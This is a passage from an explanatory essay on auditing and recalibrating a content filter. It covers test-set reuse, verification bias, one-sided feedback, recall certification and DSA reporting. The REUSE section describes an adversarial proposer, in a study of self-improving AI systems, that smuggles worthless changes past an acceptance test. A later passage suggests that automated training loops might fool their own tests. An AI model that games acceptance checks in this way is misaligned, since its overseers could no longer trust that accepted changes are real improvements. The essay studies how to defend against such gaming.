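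*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also shows that when one participant submits through several accounts, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several engineering teams that test on the same audit set and share their results would create the same problem.

### Why rejections reveal so little

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) restricts the feedback further. An analyst may explore one part of the data freely, but a test on the holdout shows only whether the hypothesis passed. The analyst stops after a few hypotheses have passed.

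They imagine a scientist who never looks at the holdout and pretends after each hypothesis that it failed. This scientist produces a list of hypotheses without using the holdout at all. If the real tests also fail, the real scientist produces exactly the same list, so the hypotheses that follow a run of failures could have been worked out in advance. In the twenty-round example, the operator would therefore need only the 8,400 labels for fixed versions, as long as testing stops at the first pass.

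Engineers build on an accepted version, so acceptance changes what they do next. Nakkiran and Błasiok limit the damage by assuming the analyst will stop soon. Engineers who maintain a filter want to continue after each success, so they need a rule for how much more evidence to demand.

### REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give such a rule, called REUSE, in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* They designed it for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, but it applies to any process that offers a series of candidates to replace a current version. REUSE is an acceptance test, which means that a proposed change must pass it on labelled items not used for tuning before the change is deployed.

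The operator draws the evaluation set before the process begins and keeps it hidden. In each round, REUSE compares the candidates with the current version, looking only at items on which the two differ. If a candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these disagreements on average. Suppose it wins $n_+$ out of $M$. The test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well:

$$\text{p-value}=P\big(\text{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\big)$$

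If this is small enough, the candidate passes. If several pass, REUSE accepts the one with the largest measured gain. The engineers learn which candidate it accepted, if any, but never see a score.

To decide what counts as small enough, REUSE starts with a total error budget $\alpha$, such as 5%, for the whole process. This is the largest acceptable chance of ever accepting a change that is no real improvement. It then divides the budget over every history that could have led to the current round. If there are $K$ candidates per round and REUSE has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, those acceptances could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ combinations of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. Every comparison receives

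$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The factors $1/[t(t+1)]$ add up to 1 over all rounds, and so do the factors $1/[(p+1)(p+2)]$ over all numbers of acceptances. The shares therefore total at most $\alpha$, even if the process runs forever. REUSE splits each share equally between the coin-flip test and a lower bound for the size of the improvement.

The table shows some of these shares for one candidate per round and a total budget of 5%. The last column gives how many of 40 disagreements a candidate would have to win. An ordinary 5% test would require 26.

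| Round | Changes already accepted | Possible histories | Share of error budget | Wins needed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0125 | 29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0042 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0014 | 31 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.00035 | 32 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.00006 | 33 |
| 20 | 3 | 969 | 0.000000006 | 38 |

Nineteen rejections in a row raise the requirement only from 29 to 33, for the reason Nakkiran and Błasiok gave. Three acceptances raise it to 38.

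Sun and colleagues show that accept-or-reject answers can mislead even when engineers see nothing else. They construct a proposer that attaches a worthless random change to each small but real improvement. The test tends to accept the pairs whose worthless change happens to score well on the evaluation set. The proposer then combines the worthless changes from the accepted pairs into one candidate, which passes despite having no real advantage. To prevent this, a test has to require more evidence as acceptances accumulate, at roughly the rate REUSE does. The proof covers one family of threshold tests with graded scores, so a better-designed test might need less evidence.

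### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a dataset for recognizing one type of forest cover from terrain and soil measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. The researchers ran the process 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 items, and used a separate set of 50,000 items to estimate whether each accepted change was a real improvement. They called an acceptance false if the change brought no gain on those 50,000 items.

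| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted | False | True gain (points) | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer in each round | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| 5% test for every candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally over all 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The counts are totals over the 30 runs, and the gains are averages. Picking the best scorer led to a false acceptance almost one time in five. REUSE made no false acceptances and ended with about the same gain.

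The experiment is weaker evidence for the full method than it appears from the table. Dividing the budget equally over all tests, with no allowance for adaptive reuse, also produced no false acceptances. REUSE had a larger gain than that rule, but much of the difference came from using 20,000 additional labelled examples to screen candidates before testing them. Under the other rules, proposers saw results from these examples, but the examples were not used for screening. When Sun and colleagues ran a variant that tested a candidate every round without this kind of screening, it accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs.

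But the coin-flip test did help in a further experiment with 10,000 evaluation items, where the researchers deliberately weakened the screening. REUSE accepted 47 changes, all real improvements, and rejected all nine worthless or harmful candidates that reached it. Without the test, six false changes got through in ten runs.

None of this involved a safety filter. All 2,000 forest plots in an evaluation set can be used to compare two classifiers, but only about four of 2,000 random messages in the running example could be used to compare two filters' miss rates.

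### Allowing for similar versions

REUSE treats every possible history as a separate opportunity for error. This is stricter than necessary when successive versions make similar mistakes, because their results on the audit set then share most of their sampling error, and testing another version adds little to the chance of a false acceptance.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) use this fact to loosen the requirements. They consider medical software that developers want to keep updating but for which good test data are hard to collect. Like REUSE, their procedures return only approval or denial. When a test approves a change, its share of the error budget also passes to later tests.

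One procedure accounts for the correlation between the versions a developer submits after each approval. In another, the developer writes down an exact plan for future updates before testing begins. The developer can depart from the plan in response to the results, but the closer the real updates stay to the planned ones, the less evidence they need to pass the test. Nobody deploys the planned versions or learns how they scored.

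In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 proposed updates, most of them beneficial, dividing the error budget equally led to two approvals on average. The average rose to 4.5 with recycling of the budget, 5 with an allowance for correlation, and 5.5 with a written plan. The methods ranked in the same order when Feng and colleagues used hospital data to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

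Most of the benefit in the simulation came from recycling, the simplest of the three ideas. A written plan is still attractive for a filter that engineers retrain on a regular schedule, because the filter's versions probably differ little and the plan already exists.

### The evidence from public benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years, apparently without the serious failures that are possible in theory. Thousands of papers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a common test. When researchers tested the same models on newly collected photographs, the models ranked in nearly the same order. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts this result and expresses deep surprise that reuse had not been a bigger problem.

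Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public rankings of 120 Kaggle competitions with final rankings based on data that the organizers used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The Ladder's own trial on a real Kaggle competition is consistent with this, since its leaderboard barely differed from the ordinary one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a related study of automatic tuning, observed no overtuning in about 60% of runs, where overtuning means that the search settles on a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already tried.

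The forest-cover results fit this pattern too. Picking the best scorer overstated a gain of 7.04 points by only 0.43 points, and the 75 false acceptances did no lasting harm to the final classifier. Given evidence like this, an engineer who only wants the best available filter could reasonably ignore adaptive reuse.

I think the objection succeeds for large test sets and for questions about which version is better.

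A ranking can be correct even if every score in it is too good, so an operator who has to report a miss rate needs accurate scores as well as a correct ranking.

Competitions also protect their test sets in ways that a training loop usually doesn't. Kaggle hides the test labels, limits how often teams can resubmit, and somewhat limits the precision of scores. Engineers who add last week's missed messages to the tuning sample, by contrast, have read those messages in full. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), reusing test data "on the face of it" invalidates the holdout method's guarantees, and the reassuring results come from settings where organizers restricted that reuse.

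The number of classes may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes. ImageNet has many classes and a filter has only two, so a reused audit set may be easier to overfit than ImageNet's test set.

### Audits with few harmful cases

The biggest difference is the number of relevant items. In the forest-cover experiment, the optimism gap for the best scorer was 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 with 10,000. If the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of items, which roughly fits these two figures, it would be about 2 points with 100 items, though this is a long extrapolation from a different task. A 2-point gap would still be smaller than the 4-point sampling error for a 20% miss rate measured on 100 harmful messages, but the larger sampling error doesn't cancel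 a bias that always makes the filter look better than it is.

Feng and colleagues found a more alarming result with a small sample. They simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and tried to exploit the results. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. When each change was tested at the 10% significance level, with no correction for repeated testing, the developer won approval for at least one inferior version 75% of the time. By the end, a standard measure of accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because most engineers are not trying to fool their own tests. An automated training loop that optimizes for a better score might come closer to it than a person would.

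When the audit set is small, a strict test can become impossible to pass. Suppose an audit set contains 100 harmful messages and the current filter misses 20 of them. In the first round, a new version would have to catch at least eight of those 20, without missing any others, to pass REUSE. By round 20, after a single earlier acceptance, the test would reject even a perfect filter. Catching all 20 missed messages gives a p-value of $2^{-20}$, or about 0.00000095, but the test would require a p-value of at most 0.00000052.

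An operator with so few harmful cases therefore has to replace the audit set often and test only a few versions on each one. At 2,000 random labels a day, collecting 100 harmful messages takes about 25 days. Once developers have used up their planned rounds, the system that Hubis and colleagues built requests a new test set and gives them the old one for tuning.

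## Audits drawn from what the filter flagged

If the filter's verdicts determine which messages reviewers check, an audit can give a badly wrong miss rate even when no engineer has seen the audit set.

Suppose reviewers in the running example label all 5,000 flagged messages and a random 1% of the passed ones. That makes 9,950 passed messages, about five times as many as in the audit described earlier. On an average day they find 1,600 harmful messages among those the filter flagged and 4 among those it passed. An analyst who puts all the labels in one spreadsheet and counts them gets a miss rate of

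$$\frac{4}{1{,}600+4}\approx0.25\%$$

The true miss rate is 20%. The spreadsheet understates it because it contains every harmful message that the filter caught but only one in a hundred of those it missed. The spreadsheet also overstates the false-alarm rate. Its labels cover 3,400 harmless messages that the filter flagged and 9,946 that it passed, which gives a rate of 25.5% when the true one is 0.34%.

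### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences which patients get the gold standard, a more reliable procedure that shows whether they have the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with positive results get the gold standard, a study will overestimate sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and underestimate specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate).

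Begg and Greenes described verification bias and a correction for it in a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that the two reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had the bias without the researchers recognizing it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies.

The correction described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* uses the patients who had the gold standard test to estimate how many of the others have the disease. In the running example, 4 of the 9,950 audited passed messages were harmful, or about 0.04%. Applying that share to the 985,050 passed messages that nobody checked gives another 396. That makes 400 missed messages out of 2,000 harmful ones, a miss rate of 20%.

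This correction works only if, among messages with the same verdict, the checked ones are as likely to be harmful as the unchecked ones. Random selection ensures that they are. If reviewers checked 9,950 passed messages that recipients had complained about, they might find 200 harmful ones, and the correction would estimate 20,000 misses a day, ten times the actual number of harmful messages. An analyst can try to adjust for whatever influenced the selection, but *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that this requires adjusting for every such factor, including unrecorded ones such as a reviewer's hunch, which is rarely logged.

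The judge also has to be equally accurate on flagged and passed messages. In a study of lung scans, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had an angiogram, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. An operator does something similar by giving flagged messages to experts and passed ones to a cheap language model. If the model recognized only half of the harmful messages the filter missed, the audit would find 2 instead of 4, and the corrected miss rate would be 11%.

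### Weighting by the chance of an audit

Inverse-probability weighting is a more general form of the same correction. If item $i$ had a known probability $\pi_i$ of entering the audit, it counts as $1/\pi_i$ items:

$$\widehat{\text{miss rate}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{harmful, passed}}1/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{all harmful}}1/\pi_i}=\frac{4\times100}{1{,}600\times1+4\times100}=20\%$$

The sums include only audited items. A missed message has a 1% chance of adding 100 to the top line and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds 1, as it should.

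On any particular day, however, the estimate depends on a handful of messages. The filter misses 400, and each has a 1% chance of being in the audit:

| Missed messages found | Chance | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 22% | 6% or 11% |
| 3 to 5 | 55% | 16% to 24% |
| 6 or 7 | 16% | 27% or 30% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 33% or more |

An operator who finds exactly 4 misses gets a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 6% to 39%. Weighting removes a large bias, but the wide interval shows that the audit had little information about misses. Medical researchers face the same problem, and the simulation study that gave the PSA example found the standard corrections inadequate when a test produces few false negatives.

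Auditing high-scoring passed messages at a higher rate can help. Suppose 300 of the 400 missed messages are among the 50,000 passed messages with the highest scores. If reviewers take half of their 9,950 labels from those 50,000 and half from the other 945,000, the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses falls from about 200 to about 150. They also find about 30 missed messages instead of 4, which gives engineers more examples to work with. But each harmful message found in the low-scoring group now counts as 190, so a single find can raise the estimate by almost half. Concentrating the audit further on likely misses would find more of them but make the estimate depend more on these rare finds. Tax authorities face the same tradeoff when they use the same audits to catch evaders and to estimate evasion.

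The operator has to record the audit probabilities when drawing the sample, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later just from knowing that somebody thought a message was worth checking.

### Retraining on one-sided labels

Verification bias gives the operator a wrong number. Retraining on the same labels can also make the filter worse, or at least keep it from improving.

Researchers call feedback one-sided when only one of a system's two verdicts leads to a label. If reviewers read only flagged messages, the operator sees the filter's false alarms but none of its misses. The measured miss rate is then zero, no matter how many messages the filter misses.

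To see what happens over several rounds, suppose engineers retrain the filter every month on labels from flagged messages alone. Each month, retraining removes a quarter of the false alarms. Meanwhile, senders replace a tenth of the harmful messages that the filter was catching with a new kind that it doesn't recognize. The daily figures would be:

| Month | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmful share of flagged messages | True miss rate |
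|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 400 | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 560 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 1,296 | 704 | 40% | 35% |
| 4 | 1,166 | 834 | 45% | 42% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 950 | 49% | 48% |

The operator can't see the columns for missed messages and the true miss rate. The visible figures look like success. Reviewers waste less time on harmless messages and find a third fewer harmful ones, so the senders seem to be giving up.

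Retraining doesn't fix this, because the new kind of message never enters the data. Treating every passed message as a harmless example is worse, because the new messages then enter the data with the wrong label and the filter learns to pass them more confidently. Real filters will usually do better than the table shows, because some new messages are similar enough to old ones for the filter to flag them, and recipients complain about others.

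Computer scientists have studied this problem under the name "apple tasting". *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes an early remedy by Helmbold and colleagues that randomly flips some negative predictions to positive, with a probability that decays over time. For a message filter, this would mean sending reviewers a few randomly chosen passed messages as if the filter had flagged them. The decay makes sense if the rule to be learned is fixed, but when traffic drifts, an operator who stops sampling passed messages will miss the next change.

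### Releasing blocked payments

A payment filter has the opposite problem. Its operator learns about missed fraud when cardholders eventually dispute the charges, but nobody finds out whether the payments it blocked were honest.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Michael Manapat explained how the payments company Stripe dealt with gaps in data caused by its own fraud filter. He described a model that worked well at first, but when engineers trained a new one a year later with the same features and algorithm, it was much worse. Manapat's explanation was that the first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new one had few examples of obvious fraud to learn from. He did not attribute the decline to fraudsters adapting, which would have been the obvious suspicion.

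The simplest remedy is to release a random 5% of the payments that the filter would have blocked and wait for disputes. Manapat illustrated it with made-up figures for a million payments:

1. The filter scores 900,000 payments below its threshold and allows them. Of these, 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent.
2. It scores 100,000 above the threshold. The operator releases 5,000 of them at random, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent.
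3. Each released payment stands for 20, so the filter would have caught about 80,000 fraudulent payments.
4. Estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

When engineers train the next model, they also give each released payment a weight of 20, so that the training data resemble what they would have been without the filter.

Releasing payments costs money, and spending as much on near-certain fraud as on doubtful cases makes little sense. Manapat therefore recommended a release probability that falls as the score rises, from fairly high just above the threshold to perhaps one in 10,000 at the top. When Stripe first tried to track recall this way over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped wildly because single payments with weights as high as 10,000 were entering or leaving the window.

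Fraudsters also tend to retry a declined card, so successive payments aren't independent. Manapat's solution was to release or block a whole checkout session together. He also pointed out that engineers can use one table of released payments to test any number of new models and thresholds. But if they keep choosing new versions by their results on the same table, they are again reusing the data adaptively.

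An operator needs to release blocked items for an audit only when it takes later events to show whether the filter was right. A reviewer can judge a blocked message, or an AI model's answer that was blocked as dangerous, without releasing it. Releasing even a few dangerous answers could do serious harm.

### Certifying recall from two audits

Some operators need a guarantee as well as an estimate. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out what an audit must contain to provide that guarantee. They write about systems that select documents for lawyers or researchers to review. The selected documents are the included pool, and the rest are the excluded pool. For a message filter, these are the flagged and passed messages.

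They first prove that labels from flagged messages alone cannot guarantee a useful upper limit on the number of misses. Suppose a method sets a limit using only those labels. If every passed message were harmful, the method would receive the same labels and report the same limit. To be correct in that case too, the limit would have to be at least 995,000, the total number of passed messages, which the operator already knew.

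Their solution is to audit each pool separately. From the included pool, the operator calculates a lower bound $M_L$ on the number of harmful items caught, and from the excluded pool an upper bound $M_U$ on the number missed. Then

$$\text{recall}\ge\frac{M_L}{M_L+M_U}$$

with 95% confidence if each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. In their worked example, a system selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers find 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 selected ones and none in a sample of 300 excluded ones. The bounds are 4,983 and 853, so recall is at least 85.3%. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered the guarantee to about 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%.

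In the running example, reviewers read every flagged message, so the count of 1,600 harmful messages is exact and the whole 5% allowance for error can go to the estimate for passed messages. If the audit finds 4 harmful messages in a sample of 9,950 passed messages, the upper bound is about 910 misses. This guarantees a recall of only 64%, although the true figure is 80%. Even if the audit found no harmful messages, it would guarantee only 84%.

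Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that better statistics can't do much about this. If the excluded pool has $N_0$ items, any valid method that usually certifies fewer than $m$ misses when there are none must label on the order of $N_0/m$ excluded items. This holds even if the method chooses each item based on earlier labels and can read the whole included pool. To guarantee 95% recall in the running example, the operator has to rule out 85 or more misses. The simple method requires labeling about 34,500 passed messages and finding none harmful, and no method with 95% reliability could average fewer than about 10,500 labels.

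The guarantee assumes that the audit labels are correct and that the operator finalized the filter before seeing them. If the judge is imperfect but recognizes at least 80% of harmful messages, for example, dividing the bound on misses by 0.8 keeps it valid.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Since July 2025, a standard template has included fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

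If a platform calculated its accuracy $a$, precision $p$ and recall $r$ from the same set of items, the three figures also reveal what share $h$ of those items broke the rules:

$$1-a=r\,h\left(\frac1p+\frac1r-2\right)$$

The left side is the share of items the system got wrong, and the right side is the sum of its false alarms and misses. The last column of the table gives the solution for $h$.

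| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | near 0 |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | near 0 |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
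| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

Violating posts don't make up 75% or 96% of what people post on X or TikTok. If those platforms each used a single set of items, that set consisted mostly of violating content, as it would if it came largely from what their systems had flagged. A recall of 94% or 99% on such a set is weak evidence of how much harmful content gets through. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 90%. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over countries or used different samples.

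Facebook's figures look worse but are more believable, since accuracy is a poor measure of misses when nearly all items are harmless, as in the running example. YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% for user content is even less reassuring, since its reported recall means the system caught about one violating item in 700.

The rules permit this variety. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the DSA never says what platforms should calculate accuracy from. A platform can have experts re-review a random sample of removals, count how many removals survive users' complaints, or describe accuracy only in words. The template also calls for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this can't be calculated, because recall depends on the harmful content that the system left up.

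Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. Its report for the second half, the first to use the template, gave 91.8%. The drop could equally be due to a new definition of accuracy or a worse filter.

### Successful appeals

Appeals are a convenient substitute for an audit because platforms already have the records. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post, calculates that the largest platforms reversed 39% of the 45 million internal complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. It calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to "a self-graded error rate".

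The share of complaints that end in a reversal is a poor estimate of the share of removals that were wrong. TikTok reversed 46% of complaints, or about 7 million decisions, but that is less than 3% of the roughly 259 million moderation actions it reported taking on its own initiative. The two counts may not cover the same decisions, but they show how far apart the two shares can be. The reversal rate also varied from 10% at YouTube to 94% at the online retailer SHEIN, and much of that spread probably reflects who complains and about what.

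Dividing reversals by all removals has the opposite fault, because many people never appeal. Suppose a tenth of the senders of the 3,400 harmless flagged messages appeal and 80% of them succeed. Dividing the 272 reversals by all flagged messages implies that 5% were flagged by mistake, when the real figure is 68%. Davy makes this objection about Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult content roughly doubled and successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that it wrongly removed more posts. But nobody can calculate Meta's precision from those figures, because people vary so much in their willingness to appeal.

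Agarwal and colleagues make better use of appeals, as a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rules, it admits a mistake, so each such reversal counts as one wrongful removal. The bound holds regardless of who chooses to appeal, though it may be well below the true number. In their example, a platform with a 3% error target makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. At least 4.7% were wrong, so the platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken or granted out of goodwill.

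Some reversals have other causes. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned more than three quarters of the 1,500 decisions it ruled on. In some of those cases the platform hadn't supplied the content for review.

A lower bound on errors can also show only that a filter makes many mistakes, not that it makes few. A platform with few reversals may have a good filter, users who are discouraged from appealing, or strict appeal reviewers. If it defines accuracy as the share of removals that aren't reversed on appeal, it can improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so there is usually no target that the reversals could show a platform has missed.

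Appeals don't help measure misses, because people appeal against removals, not against harmful posts that stayed up. Agarwal and colleagues use confirmed user reports instead. If a platform removed a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 reports of violating posts it had left up, its recall was at most 88%, provided the million includes every violating post it removed by any route. The true recall could be far lower. If recipients in the running example reported 40 of the 400 missed messages, we could conclude only that recall was at most 97.6%.

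## Separating measurement, decision and adjustment

A random audit gives the operator a fair estimate of the miss rate. It stops being fair evidence if the operator also uses the same labels to choose a remedy and then to confirm that the remedy worked. To avoid this, an operator can treat recalibration as four decisions and control what information goes into each:

1. Has the error rate changed?
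2. Is the change worth acting on?
3. What should engineers change in the filter?
4. Should the operator accept the new version?

### Who decides, and on which data

In the running example, the operator might arrange the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who decides | On which data | What the engineers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the miss rate changed? | The audit team | A fresh random sample of messages | The estimated rate and its margin of error |
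| Is it worth acting on? | The manager responsible for harm to users, or a rule written in advance | The estimate, the likely cost of more false alarms, reviewers' workload | Whether to start work, and on what kind of harm |
| What should change? | The engineers | The tuning sample, complaints, old audit labels | Everything |
| Should the new version go live? | Someone who did not build it, or a rule written in advance | A second fresh random sample | Accept or reject |

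An audit can test statistically whether the miss rate has changed, but deciding whether to act on a change also requires weighing missed messages against false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 100 of the 400 missed messages but flag another 5,000 harmless ones. Statistics can't determine whether that trade is worthwhile, and neither the auditors nor the engineers are especially qualified to decide.

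Engineers can use the tuning sample however they like, because nobody will treat their results on it as evidence of how well the new version works. The acceptance test provides that evidence, so engineers see only whether the new version passed, for the reasons given earlier about reusing an audit set.

The acceptance test for a new version of the filter should run the old and new versions on the same fresh messages. Comparing the new version's audit with the one that prompted the change tends to overstate the improvement because of regression to the mean. Operators act when an audit looks bad, and audits look bad partly by chance. Suppose the true miss rate stays at 20%, and the operator recalibrates whenever an audit of 100 harmful messages shows more than 25%. About 9% of audits will exceed that threshold, with an average miss rate of 27.5%. If the engineers then make a change that does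 nothing, the next audit will show 20% on average, and the change will seem to have removed more than a quarter of the misses.

The main drawback of separate samples is the delay. Reviewers need another 25 days to collect a second sample of 100 harmful messages, although engineers can work on the filter in the meantime. An operator facing a sudden new scam can't wait that long, but it can deploy a temporary rule at once, as long as it records the rule as untested and removes it if it later fails.

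The operator doesn't have to throw any labels away. Once it has decided whether to act, it can give the first sample to the engineers for tuning, and it can do the same with the second sample after the acceptance test. Labels that have been used for tuning can't be used for testing afterwards.

### Separate data, deciders and incentives

The table separates the data and the deciders, meaning that the labels in the acceptance test played no part in choosing the change, and the person who accepts the change did not build it. An operator can also separate incentives by making sure that this person gains nothing from accepting the change.

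An independent reviewer can't make up for reused data. Suppose engineers set the threshold to let through 5 of 100 harmful messages, then give those 100 messages to an outside reviewer whose fee doesn't depend on the result. Any reviewer would find 5 misses, because the engineers chose the threshold to produce that result on those messages.

The effect of separating only the data is less clear. For example, one engineer at a small company might build the filter, test it, and get a bonus if the measured miss rate falls to 15%. If the engineer used fresh random messages for every test, each result would be a fair estimate on its own.

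The engineer can still choose how many times to test. A filter that truly misses 20% of harmful messages has about a 13% chance of missing 15% or less in a fresh sample of 100. If the engineer orders another sample after every result above 15%, the chance of getting 15% or less within five samples is about 50%. The engineer also decides whether borderline messages are harmful. Reclassifying 5 of 20 missed messages as harmless lowers the miss rate from 20 in 100 to 15 in 95, or 15.8%, with no change to the filter.

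Even an honest engineer who knows the filter well can easily find a reason to attribute a surprising result to an odd sample. Codes of ethics for accountants call the danger of evaluating one's own earlier work the self-review threat, and list it separately from the self-interest threat, which comes from having something to gain. Replacing the engineer's bonus with a flat salary would reduce the self-interest threat but not the self-review threat.

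Keeping the audit data separate from the filter should come first, because no other safeguard can replace it. A small company can then get much of the benefit of having a second person decide on recalibration by writing rules before the test. The engineer can fix the sample size, the pass mark and the number of attempts, and reviewers can label messages without knowing which ones the filter missed. But without someone else involved in the decision, nobody will notice if the engineer breaks the rules.

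### Calibrators and controls in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories separate data in much the same way. They calibrate a test with a material of known properties, then check it with a control, another sample whose result they should be able to predict. Under US regulations (eCFR, *Analytic Systems*), a laboratory may use calibration material as a control only if it comes from a different production batch than the material used to calibrate the test or set its cut-off.

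Some test kits blur this distinction by including a "control" that the laboratory also uses to calculate the cut-off between positive and negative results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates US medical laboratories, addressed these kits in a 2017 letter to state inspectors, *Clarification Regarding the Use of Control Materials as Calibrators*. CMS counts such a control as a calibrator, whatever the manufacturer calls it, and requires the laboratory to test another control as well. In the letter's example, an antibody test uses normal human serum both to check that a plate of samples is valid and to interpret every patient's result. Unless the laboratory adds a second negative control, no negative control goes through the whole process as a patient's specimen does.

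Suppose a test kit sets its cut-off at twice the negative control's reading. If the control has deteriorated and reads a third of what it should, the cut-off also falls to a third of its proper level, and healthy patients test positive. The control still passes, because its reading is always half the cut-off. A fresh negative control from another lot would read above the cut-off and reveal the fault. A filter threshold has the same problem if engineers check it on the same sample they used to set it.

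The laboratory rules in the eCFR require laboratories to rotate the testing of controls among everyone who performs the test, and to treat controls in the same way as patients' specimens. They don't require a separate person to test the controls, which are also meant to reveal operators' mistakes. If a specialist tested them all, the results wouldn't reveal the other operators' mistakes. The equivalent for a filter is to send test messages through the whole live system, including any human reviewers, instead of scoring them on an engineer's computer.

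### Who may evaluate an air monitor

US air-monitoring rules go further and address who does the checking. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the state and local agencies that run monitors for pollutants such as ozone must check each gas monitor at least every two weeks with gas of a known concentration. They must do this before making any adjustment, because a later check wouldn't show how far off the earlier readings were.

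Each monitor also gets a fuller evaluation once a year. For state networks, the gas standards and equipment "must not be the same" as those used for calibration, but having someone other than the routine site operator carry out the evaluation is only recommended ("should").

The rules are stricter for companies that monitor the air as part of an application for a pollution permit. They need a quarterly evaluation by someone outside the organization that does the monitoring. A company can use its own staff only if at least two levels of management separate the people who audit from the people who take the routine measurements. The 2008 edition of EPA's *Appendix A to Part 58* already made different personnel a requirement for permit applicants but only a preference for state networks. A likely reason for the difference is that applicants have more to gain from favorable readings.

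The closest parallel to recalibrating a filter is the procedure for updating the calibration of a whole model of particle monitor. Either the manufacturer or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can propose an update, ideally as a firmware change. The new calibration should be based on two recent years of measurements from sites where the monitor stands beside a reference instrument. Tests on data from other years must then show that more sites would meet the goal of keeping average error within 10%. The manufacturer needs the EPA's approval to make the update.

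In this procedure, audit data can help to confirm that a new calibration works, but they "should not be used as the basis of the calibration", so that they remain independent. The operator of a filter could adopt this rule almost word for word.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

European law is broader and vaguer. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the original wording of the AI Act's rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they enter service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

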